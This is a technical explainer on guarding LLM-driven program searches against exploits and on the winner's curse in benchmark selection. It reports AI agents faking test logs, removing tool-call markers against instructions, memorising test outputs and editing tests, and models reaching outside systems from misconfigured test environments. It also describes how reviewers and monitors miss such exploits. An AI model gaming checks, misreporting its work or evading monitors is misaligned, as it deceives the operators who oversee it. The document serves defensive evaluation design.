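The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Sakana AI with researchers at the University of British Columbia, is a search in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. Its agents sometimes invented a tool's output instead of running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one case in which the agent wrote a log showing that tests had passed, although it had never run them, and later treated the log as real.

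The researchers set up a search to fix this fault. The agent's code added markers to its record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the language model's own text, the evaluator counted this as an imitated tool call. Scores ranged from 0 to 2.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one program reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, which the instructions forbade. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the evaluator found none in its text, whether or not it was still inventing results. Another program in the same search scored 1.67 by actually fixing part of the problem. A search that returned only its top scorer would have chosen the exploit over this better program.

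The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and found that such exploits were more frequent without this precaution. Hiding the functions failed here because they looked for markers that came from code the agent could edit. The researchers caught the exploit because the system keeps a record of every change. A sturdier design would have the tools log each call outside the agent's code and compare the agent's claims with that log. A safeguard inside editable code can also disappear by accident over a long run of edits.

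### Bans on language features

An evaluator can parse a candidate before running it and reject it if it uses certain features. Google Cloud's list for Python bans the modules `sys` and `os`, which give access to the system, and `inspect`, which examines running code. It also bans the functions `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, and `getattr` and `setattr`, which look up and change an object's attributes by name.

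The check takes little compute and blocks the most obvious routes to the evaluator. But the list does not include `open`, Python's function for reading and writing files, and adding it would not stop candidates from reading files, because many numerical libraries can do so too. The ban also rejects legitimate programs, since `getattr` has many harmless uses. A check written for Python cannot inspect a kernel written in CUDA. A ban is useful for filtering candidates before they run, but it cannot replace a separate process and restricted file access.

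### Repeated runs and fresh inputs

Google Cloud also suggests running a candidate twice on the same input and requiring identical output, to catch programs that exploit randomness. Each run needs a new process, or the candidate could store its first answer and return it again. Packing programs that start from random positions would fail this test, so the evaluator should supply the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The test doesn't catch programs with memorised answers, because they return the same output every time.

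If the evaluator generates new test cases after the candidate's code is final, the code cannot contain memorised answers to them. Google Cloud also advises fixing the random seeds so that a program always gets the same score, but then every candidate faces the same cases and the search can gradually fit them. Operators can instead draw a new secret seed for each comparison and run both the candidate and the incumbent on the resulting cases. This keeps the comparison fair but requires rerunning the incumbent each time.

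Fresh inputs don't help with the 26 circles, because that task has only one case. They also don't help when the right answer hardly depends on the input. In about 20 of the 200 KernelBench tasks that Lange, Sun and colleagues examined, new random inputs changed the output by less than 0.01. One task applied softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to lists with only one entry. The result is always 1, whatever the earlier calculations produce, and the later steps only turn that 1 into another constant. A kernel that hard-coded the 1 ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch, and this shortcut is correct for every possible input.

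Operators can find such tasks before launch by running the reference solution on several inputs and comparing the outputs. Lange, Sun and colleagues also exclude tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If the evaluator tolerates errors of 0.01, a program that returns only zeros passes those tasks.

The input size should also vary if the algorithm has to work at more than one size. For some simple operations in robust-kbench, kernels the search had tuned at one size performed worse at others, while a kernel for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

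In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld found that held-out tests barely improved detection, while a language model that reviewed the solutions was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Fresh inputs are still worth using in a search because they are easy to generate and leave no fixed set of cases to memorise.

### External timing

When speed is part of the score, the clock has to run outside the candidate's process, as it does in the code above, so that the candidate cannot change it. The clock starts before the candidate receives its input, so the candidate cannot do the work early, and it stops when the evaluator has the full output. Waiting for the full output also avoids a common error in timing GPU code. The main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on, so a clock that stops when the candidate's function returns may stop while the GPU is still calculating.

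However, the external clock also counts the time it takes to start the process and pass the data. Suppose this takes 5 milliseconds, and a new candidate cuts the calculation from 1 millisecond to 0.5. The measured times are 6 and 5.5 milliseconds, so a program that is twice as fast appears only 9% faster. If each launch handles 1,000 different inputs, the measured times are 1,005 and 505 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.99 times.

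Kernel researchers can also read the time from a hardware profiler, which records how long each kernel occupies the GPU. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses NVIDIA's profiler, whereas the CUDA Engineer averaged timing signals over 2,000 runs. The profiler leaves out CPU overhead, which can dominate the measured time of a small kernel, but it also leaves out any real work that a candidate moves to the CPU. An evaluator that records both the profiler time and a time that includes CPU work can flag a candidate that looks much faster on one measure and no faster on the other.

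Physical limits give a further check on measured times. If a GPU's memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes per second and a kernel has to read 3 gigabytes from it, the kernel needs at least 1 millisecond. A measured time of 0.1 milliseconds means the kernel skipped work or the clock is wrong. Google Cloud gives a rougher rule that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.

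### No network access

A candidate with an internet connection could download a published packing of the 26 circles and match the record without finding anything. It could also send a heavy calculation to a faster machine, or copy the evaluator's files to a place where a later candidate can read them. Blocking network access for the process that runs the candidate prevents all three.

Blocking network access does not remove answers that are already on the machine, for instance in an installed software package. The language model may also reproduce a published solution from its training data in the program it writes. Coding agents need a network connection if their model runs on another company's servers, so operators should allow traffic to that service and block the rest.

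### Testing the isolation before launch

Weak separation is common even in widely used evaluators. In April 2026 Buntz reported that a team at the University of California, Berkeley had audited eight influential benchmarks for AI agents by building an agent to exploit their scoring systems. The agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. The researchers called the problem a systemic failure of isolation. Their agent was designed to cheat, so its scores do not measure how often ordinary models do so. But an optimiser that favours any high score can also end up exploiting the scoring system, and an evaluator written for a single search usually gets far less scrutiny than a famous benchmark.

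Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be offline but had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known about the connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists checking every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have helped.

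Operators can test their own isolation by submitting harmless programs that try to break it:

| What the test program does | Result if the isolation works |
|---|---|
| Tries to change the evaluator's files and read the expected answers | Both attempts fail |
| Replaces the overlap check in its own process, then returns stacked circles | The evaluator rejects the circles |
| Returns its output memory without writing to it | The evaluator reports a wrong answer |
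| Waits two seconds and sets its own clock back | The evaluator records at least two seconds |
| Leaves a file and a background process behind | The next program finds neither |
| Contacts a server that the operators control, by name and by numerical address | No request reaches the server |

The operators should run these programs through the same queue, on the same machines and with the same settings as real candidates. An attempt can also fail because the test program has a bug, so they should first run each program in a disposable copy of the system with the relevant protection switched off, where it should succeed. They should repeat the tests whenever they change the evaluator, the machines or the network settings.

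## Reviewing high scorers for exploits before they become parents

Separate processes and locked files stop many exploits, but a program can still score highly by returning memorised answers or using an unnoticed gap in the scoring rules. Operators can add a check between scoring and storage to keep suspicious programs out of the population. The check can be a mathematical limit on the score, extra tests, a second language model that reads the code, or human review.

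### How one exploit takes over a population

Suppose a candidate for the circle task disables the overlap check and scores 13, while the best valid program scores 2.63. Under FunSearch's selection rule at temperature T = 0.1, the odds of selecting the exploit over the valid program are about 10⁴⁵ to 1. An exploit with a small gain takes over more slowly. If it scores 2.70, the odds are only 2 to 1 at T = 0.1, but they rise to about 1,100 to 1 when T falls to 0.01.

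OpenEvolve selects parents by rank, so on a full island of five programs, a program that gains even slightly from an exploit can become the parent of 70% of new candidates. Most edits change only a few passages, so its children usually keep the exploit. A child that loses it drops to about 2.6 and ranks below those that keep it. Once four children with the exploit have displaced the island's legitimate programs, every parent on that island uses it. Two exchanges between neighbouring islands can then spread the exploit to all five islands. After that, a legitimate improvement from 2.630 to 2.635 scores too low to survive on any of them.

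### Copying through prompts and shared records

An exploit can also spread without becoming a parent, because the loop shows the model other high-scoring programs as examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how readily AI agents pick up an exploit from code they read. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. They could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents broke the rule, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted exploit in it. In one of the experiments, every agent that broke the rule wrote its own version of the code, so a filter for duplicated text would not have stopped the spread.

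Vaid then added a language model that reviewed each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 exploits. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to break the rule. A search should therefore keep rejected programs out of the parent pool, out of prompts, and out of any history its agents can open. Operators still need a copy, which they can store where agents have no access.

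Starting each candidate in a new session also seems to help. When agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted exploit broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

These agents had a stronger incentive to cheat than agents in most searches, because honest code could not pass the faulty test. How an agent responds to an exploit also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) notes that an agent must be both able to implement a copied exploit and willing to use it. Most of the open-weight models in that study, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copied almost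 nothing.

### The Vesper experiment

In Vesper, the agent-based search built at the Japanese company NEC, a separate agent session reads a candidate's code after the evaluator scores it and decides whether the code solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper keeps programs flagged as exploits out of the pool of parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the reviewer on the 26-circle problem in May 2026. Two OpenAI models, the stronger gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini, took turns writing the programs, and the cheaper model did all the reviewing. The experiment also varied whether agents could search a database of past attempts. Each condition had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens, including reviews.

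The impossible scores above 10 billion all came from the stronger model's unreviewed runs. To get a usable result from the unreviewed runs, Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards discarded every score above 3 and reported the best remaining score.

| Model writing the programs | Access to past attempts | Programs per run, reviewed / unreviewed | Share flagged | Best score, reviewed | Best score up to 3, unreviewed |
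|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 338 / 452 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 / 742 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 / 110 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 / 90 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The reviewer flagged nothing in the weaker model's runs. This is probably not only because it misses exploits in code like its own, since the same model's unreviewed runs also produced no impossible scores.

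Flags were twice as common when the stronger model could search past attempts, but with two runs per condition, the difference could be chance. It would also fit Vaid's finding that exploits spread through shared records, though the agents would have had to learn from exploits that the reviewer missed, because Vesper is supposed to add only approved programs to the database.

### Did the review improve the search?

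Ishibashi and colleagues write that the stronger model did better with the reviewer than without it, because the search then built only on sound programs. Their results support this only if scores above 10 billion count as failures. If those scores are excluded instead, the reviewed runs tie in one of the four comparisons and lose in the other three.

Some of the loss may come from producing fewer programs. The stronger model produced about a quarter fewer when part of the budget went to reviews. Ishibashi and colleagues give the same explanation for the weaker model, but its reviewed runs produced only 3% to 8% fewer programs, which hardly accounts for a drop from 2.63598 to 2.61232. With so few runs, luck is at least as likely an explanation.

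It is more surprising that the unreviewed searches reached 2.63599 at all. Scores above 3 were discarded only after the runs ended, so exploits scoring in the billions could become parents during the search. The exploits may have appeared late, or they may have ruined only one of the two runs, which the table would not show because it reports only the better one. The search also draws 30% of its parents from outside the top fifth, which gives legitimate programs some chance of being selected until exploits displace them. And 2.63599 is about the best score reported for this task, so a population without exploits had almost no room to score higher.

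The experiment therefore does not establish that reading every program works better than a simple limit on the score, only that a search with neither would have returned a worthless program as its best result. A better test would use a task on which legitimate programs are still far from the best known score, apply the limit during the search, and include many more runs.

### A sharper limit from the area of the square

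The cut at 3 is a convenient round number, but a short calculation gives a limit with a proof. The circles don't overlap and all lie inside a square of area 1, so their total area is at most 1:

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

Let S be the sum of the radii. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

(S/26)² ≤ (r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²)/26 ≤ 1/(26π)

Multiplying by 26² gives S² ≤ 26/π, so S is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. The earlier limit of 13 used only the fact that no radius can exceed 1/2. No packing reaches 2.877, because that would take 26 equal circles with no gaps between them.

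The evaluator can check every candidate against this limit with almost no extra computation. With an allowance for rounding, the limit never rejects a valid packing. In Vesper's unreviewed runs, it would have removed the same programs as the cut at 3, because no program scored between 2.63599, the best remaining score, and 3.

But the limit is about 9% above the best known packing, so a program that disables the overlap check and enlarges every circle of that packing by 9% scores 2.873 and passes. An exploit that scores 2.64 is more dangerous because it looks like a new record. The limit also fails to catch a program that gains 0.000013 from a lenient tolerance, or one that prints 26 memorised positions and gets a valid score for them.

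In circle packing, an exact check of the final positions catches packings that have been enlarged or that rely on a lenient tolerance. Having a reviewer read the code is more useful when the program must work on inputs the evaluator never tries, because checking a few outputs can't establish whether it does.

### Precision, recall and F1

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake, flagging legitimate programs and missing exploits. *Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are exploits, and *recall* is the share of exploits that the reviewer flags.

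Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 80 are exploits. A reviewer flags 76 candidates, 67 of them correctly. The reviewer's precision is 67/76, or 88%, and its recall is 67/80, or 84%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.86 here. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything.

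Precision depends on how common exploits are. The reviewer in this example wrongly flags about 1% of honest programs. If only 8 of the 1,000 candidates were exploits, it would catch about 7 and raise about 10 false alarms. Its precision would fall to around 40%, even though its error rates had not changed.

F1 gives false alarms and missed exploits equal weight, which does not suit an algorithm search. A false alarm usually discards one candidate, and the loop will produce others like it, but a missed exploit can become the ancestor of every later candidate. If a run produces 26 exploits and the reviewer misses each with a chance of one in six, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (5/6)²⁶, or 99%. With a miss rate of 1%, it is still 23%. These figures assume independent misses. In practice, the reviewer will tend to catch or miss similar exploits together, which makes a first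 miss less likely but further misses more likely once one happens. Operators should choose a reviewer with high recall and accept some false alarms.

### Model reviewers, held-out tests and file comparisons

EvilGenie compares three ways of finding exploits. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and edit the test script and most of the test cases, which were in the same folder as the problem. The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. People checked 27 submissions that one of the methods had flagged.

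The model reviewers did best. Among 308 submissions with 12 confirmed exploits, a GPT-5 reviewer missed two exploits and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Most of its mistakes came from problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several right answers. On the clear problems, it missed no exploits and wrongly flagged one submission. People read only the flagged submissions and a sample of the rest, so the reviewer may have missed more than two exploits.

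Both misses involved programs written to match a wrong test. The reviewer did not have the test cases, so such a program could look like an honest mistake. A reviewer in a search should therefore get the evaluator's code and test cases along with the candidate and the task description.

Held-out tests were less reliable. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were exploits, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an edge case, and each failed just one held-out test. Three more submissions used such shortcuts and passed every visible and held-out test.

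A comparison of the test files before and after each session found one edited script and five deletions, all by Google's Gemini agent. None produced a false score, because the program tested with the edited script was also correct under the original, and the deletions came after the tests had passed. In a search that scores candidates with a clean copy of the evaluator, such changes could not affect the official score, but operators can still use them to detect an agent that interferes with its tests.

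Held-out tests catch exploits much better when they differ in kind from the visible tests. EvilGenie's held-out tests were a random sample of the same test suite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents tests of single features and holds back tests that combine them. For instance, a database program might pass separate tests for joining, grouping and filtering tables but fail a query that does all three. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from small parsers to an operating system kernel. Its main measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

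On one task, a search that used OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a compiler for the programming language C. It produced these two programs:

| Program | Length | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real but incomplete compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A table of memorised outputs | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. The search had already found the real compiler but selected the table because it ranked programs by the visible tests alone. More searching didn't reliably narrow the gap, which never closed in these experiments, and the largest gaps often grew.

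A gap between the two test suites does not prove that a program is an exploit. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. The distinction matters little for choosing parents, because neither kind of program does what the operators want, but it matters more to whoever repairs the evaluator.

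Once operators use extra tests or a model reviewer to choose parents, those checks are no longer independent, and the search can drift towards exploits that they miss. The operators need separate tests, and ideally a different reviewer, for the final result.

### Finding an exploit in a session log

Reading the finished program does not always reveal an exploit when a coding agent wrote it. The agent might find the expected answers in a forgotten file, work out a short formula that reproduces them and submit only the formula. The evidence is then in the log of the agent's commands.

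These logs are hard to review. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes HackBench, a benchmark that Meta released in October 2026 to test how well language models review them. It contains 169 logs from agents doing automated research. In 41 of them, the agents exploited the evaluation themselves. Meta inserted exploits into the other 128 and adjusted the later output to match. A log contains 264 commands on average, and the median number of offending commands is one.

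The reviewer must name the exact offending commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of 64.88 on a scale of 100. Meta's own Muse Wonder got 61.47, and every other model stayed below 53. An F1 near 65 could mean that precision and recall are both about 65%, or that the model finds 92% of the offending commands but only half of its flags are correct. Some models raised many false alarms, and others missed many exploits.

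HackBench's scores are not directly comparable with EvilGenie's. HackBench gives no credit to a reviewer that correctly decides a log contains an exploit but points to the wrong command, although the reviewer's warning would be enough to keep the program out of a population.

Model reviewers also rely heavily on what agents write about their own actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) discusses results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of exploits in command-line tasks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest logs, model reviewers caught 82% of exploits when they saw the agent's reasoning and the instruction that had told it to cheat. They caught 62% when that instruction was removed and the reasoning no longer mentioned cheating outright, and 44% when they saw only the commands and their output.

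Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector that costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per log. It caught 83% of exploits when it could see the agent's reasoning, but a version trained on commands and output alone caught only 23%. Such a detector can screen every session, but it would miss most exploits by an agent that doesn't write down what it is doing.

Comments could mislead a reviewer of finished programs, because the model that writes a candidate also writes its comments. A comment that describes a memorised table as "optimised starting positions" may persuade a reviewer that the table is legitimate. The operators can remove comments before the review, so that the reviewer has to work out what the program does from the code alone.

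### Do stronger models exploit more?

In the Vesper experiment the reviewer flagged only the stronger model's programs, and Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more review. More recent measurements seem to contradict this. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public benchmark of how often AI agents exploit flaws in their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, far more capable than either model in the Vesper experiment, had a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for other recent models, with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

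Both findings can hold because a model must be both able and willing to produce an exploit. Vesper compared two models from the same company and period. If they were about equally willing, the more capable one would produce more exploits. Developers can also train a model to be less willing as it becomes more capable, and the low rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are consistent with that. Vesper's two models are too few to establish a general trend.

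The two rates also measure different things. Gray Swan tests whether an agent exploits a flaw in a set scenario. Vesper's figure is the share of programs that a reviewer flagged during a long search. It can include accidents, such as a numerical error that returns an enormous radius, and any model will produce some of these.

Cheating rates also vary with the tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate in the comparison, but nearly three times Gray Swan's figure for the same model. Operators can't assume that either rate applies to their own evaluator.

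Review is still necessary when the exploit rate is low, because a search produces many candidates and one exploit is enough to affect parent selection. Suppose 0.8% of candidates are exploits, independently of one another. A run of 338 candidates, the size of Vesper's smaller reviewed runs with the stronger model, would then contain about three exploits, with a 93% chance of at least one. A run of 1,510 candidates, OpenEvolve's number in the same comparison, would contain about twelve.

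The exploits that remain may also be harder to recognise. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that exploits now take more steps, and more complicated ones. This is a reason not to have a cheaper model review a stronger one's programs, as Vesper did. The reviewer should be at least as capable as the model it reviews.

A strong reviewer is expensive, but it doesn't have to read every candidate. When an island is full at five programs, the evaluator can discard, without review, any candidate that scores below all five. The evaluator can apply the score limit first, then the extra tests, and call the reviewer only for candidates that are about to enter the population or appear in a prompt.

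### When a person should read the code

Vesper's reviewer flagged an average of 26 programs per run in one condition and 92 in the other, too many for someone to read carefully each day. The search can hold flagged programs outside the population while it continues with the others, and a person can review them later and release any that don't use an exploit.

The reviewer should start with any program that scores above a proven limit, because such a score means the measurement is wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. Rejecting such a program leaves the bug in place, and another candidate may exploit it for a smaller gain that looks plausible. The reviewer should find the flaw, fix the evaluator and add the program to the set of deliberately wrong programs that the evaluator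 must reject. The reviewer must also remove the program and its descendants from the search.

After that, it makes sense to read one example of each new kind of flagged program, since more copies of the same trick add little information. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's rule for the coding agents is also useful in a search. They sent a submission to a person if the held-out tests, the file comparison or any of five model reviewers flagged it. Requiring all the methods to agree would have missed the cases that only one of them caught.

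A program that scores unusually far above earlier ones is worth reading even if it passes every check. On the circle task, the best human result and AlphaEvolve's differ by only about 0.002, so a score 0.05 above the record is much more likely to be an exploit than a discovery. On a new task with no record, the operators can compare the size of the improvement with earlier ones in the same search.

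Finally, a person should read a random sample of the high scorers that the reviewer approved, because the flagged programs don't show what the reviewer misses. If 50 sampled programs contain no exploits, up to about 6% of all approved programs could still contain them, at the 95% confidence level. A larger sample narrows this range.

People miss exploits too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes both human inspection and model reviewers as potentially unreliable, and plants exploits in tasks so that software can detect their use. A reviewer who suspects a program should therefore try to construct an input on which it gives a wrong answer. One such input proves the program is incorrect, whatever the code looks like, and can be added to the evaluator's tests.

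## Why the best benchmark score overstates the gain

Even when the evaluator is sound and no candidate cheats, the best score in a search is usually too high. Suppose four programs would each solve 75% of all problems of some kind, and an evaluator tests each on its own random sample of 16. The highest of the four scores will average about 86% by chance. An operator who keeps the top scorer and trusts its score will overestimate the program by about 11 percentage points on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

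The best score tends to overstate the gain whenever scores depend on chance or on a sample of test items. The transaction-scheduling evaluator, for example, draws its workload at random, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated each run's best program before comparing search strategies.

The *selection set* consists of the benchmark items whose scores decide which candidates the search keeps. The *held-out set* consists of items that never influence which candidates the search proposes or keeps. The *incumbent* is the current best program, which a candidate must beat to replace it.

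### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the error for a loop that writes K candidates, scores them all on the same n items and picks the highest scorer. On average, the winner's measured gain over the incumbent exceeds its true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

The symbols mean the following:

- κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.
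- s, which enters through σ and h², is the true spread, the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains.
- v is the between-candidate noise variance per item, which is half the variance, across items, of the difference between two candidates' results. If each result is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, v = 0.05 means that two equally good candidates get different results on 10% of items.
- σ is the spread of the measured gains, √(s² + v/n).
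- h² is s²/σ², the share of the measured variance that comes from real differences.
- c is the error that all K candidates share because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same items. E[c] is its average, which is zero if the items are fresh.

The formula assumes that both the true gains and the errors follow normal distributions.

If four candidates have a true spread of 3 points (s = 0.03) and v = 0.05, then 16 fresh items give σ = √(0.0009 + 0.05/16) = 0.0634 and h² = 0.0009/0.0634² = 0.224. The overstatement is 0.776 × 0.0634 × 1.03 = 0.051, or about 5 points. With 256 items, σ falls to 0.0331, h² rises to 0.822, and the overstatement drops to about 0.6 points.

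| Items | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.5 points | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 4.2 points | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 3.4 points | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Choosing with the larger set gives a smaller measured lead but a better program. Writing 16 candidates instead of four, again scored on 16 items, increases the real part of the lead from 1.5 to 2.5 points, but it also increases the part due to luck from 5.1 to 8.7 points.

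These figures describe the top scorer before the loop accepts or rejects it. The acceptance step increases the overestimate when most candidates are harmful, because a harmful candidate can pass only by luck. Suppose a single candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The candidate looks better than the incumbent 16% of the time. When it does, its score is 7.6 points too high on average, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points when the true change is a loss of 5.

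### What more attempts do to a record

More attempts can also raise the best score even when scores are measured without error. On circle packing, a single OpenEvolve run scored 2.5472 on average, while the best of 40 runs scored 2.6234. The better packing is real, but a method that gets more attempts will look better than an equally good one that gets fewer.

The best score can overstate what the evolutionary search itself contributed. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search strategies with a baseline in which a model wrote each program from the task description alone, without seeing earlier attempts. Each program from the search used about six times as many tokens as a baseline program, so comparing equal numbers of programs gave the search about six times the token budget. With equal tokens and exploits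 removed, the search beat the baseline by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and strategy. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The search was still improving when the comparison ended, so longer runs could widen these margins.

### Hu and Tang's preregistered study

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. They wrote down the design and hypotheses before the first run. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They ran the smaller one on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), matching bank customers' messages to 77 intents (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). They ran the larger one only on TREC.

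In each of 20 rounds, the loop gave the model the current instruction and four mistakes that instruction had caused, and the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on the selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The four mistakes came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

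Each of the four combinations of model and task had nine arms of eight runs each. Three arms used the keep-if-better rule with 16, 64 or 256 selection items. The other six used stricter acceptance rules, which did not beat keep-if-better over whole runs.

| Model and task | Excess of final selection score over held-out accuracy: 16 / 64 / 256 items | Held-out gain: 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
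| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in the excess was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, even though no exploit was involved.

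The formula, adjusted for acceptance, also predicted the average error well in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the items. With 16 items, accepted candidates' scores overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. The formula was less accurate for individual combinations of model and task. For the small model on TREC, it predicted 5.9 points, but the actual error was 1.9.

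The best score also overstated the gain with a newer model and a different kind of search. GEPA, a program that evolves instructions, keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one with the best validation score. Hu and Tang started it from an instruction that was already good, using Qwen3.5-4B as the task model. With 16 validation items, the gain according to GEPA's scores was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the gains according to its scores were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

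A larger selection set makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't always produce a better program, because each candidate takes more evaluations to test. When GEPA started from a one-sentence instruction with a limit of 2,250 evaluations, its pool grew to 91 candidates with 16 items but only 9 with 256. The real gains on TREC were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. MIPROv2, another optimiser, chose from nearly the same proposed instructions regardless of set size, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 items to 11.4 with 256.

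All these experiments optimised instructions. The same statistics apply to a program that an evaluator scores on a sample of items, but the size of the error depends on how much the candidates differ and how noisy the scores are.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks better candidates

Suppose an incumbent's true solve rate is 70%, but by luck it got 50 of the 64 selection items right (78%). A candidate with a true solve rate of 74% will get about 47 right on average, but it needs 51 to replace the incumbent. If its luck is independent of the incumbent's, its chance of doing so is just under 20%. If the incumbent had instead scored 45, about what its true rate predicts, that chance would have been about 70%. The loop normally keeps the incumbent's old score or reruns it on the same items, so the lucky score stays in place until a candidate beats it.

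Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker when a candidate benefits from the same luck as the incumbent. A light rewrite often does, because it gives the same answers to most items.

Their data fit the idea but do not prove it. In runs where they also measured every candidate on the held-out items, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on the held-out items fell only to 16%. But most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the size of the measurement error, so the loop may have missed very little.

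Drawing new selection items each round and rescoring the incumbent on them removes the luck in its earlier score. Hu and Tang tried this in a small experiment on TREC with 64 items and three runs per version. The loop accepted about twice as many changes, 39% of them harmful, up from 25%, and its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. An incumbent with a lucky score is harder for both harmful and good candidates to beat, which helps when most candidates are harmful. Three runs are too few to settle which effect is larger in general.

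### Reusing the same items for hundreds of rounds

Most searches score every round on the same items, so the error from lucky scores can build up over rounds. In Hu and Tang's keep-if-better runs with 16 items, the benchmark overstated the total gain since the start by an average of 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

Testing many programs on the same items would do limited harm if the operators had fixed all the programs beforehand. For k such programs tested on n items, with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 256 items and 95% confidence, this allows an error of up to 8.5 points for one program and 14.4 points for 1,000.

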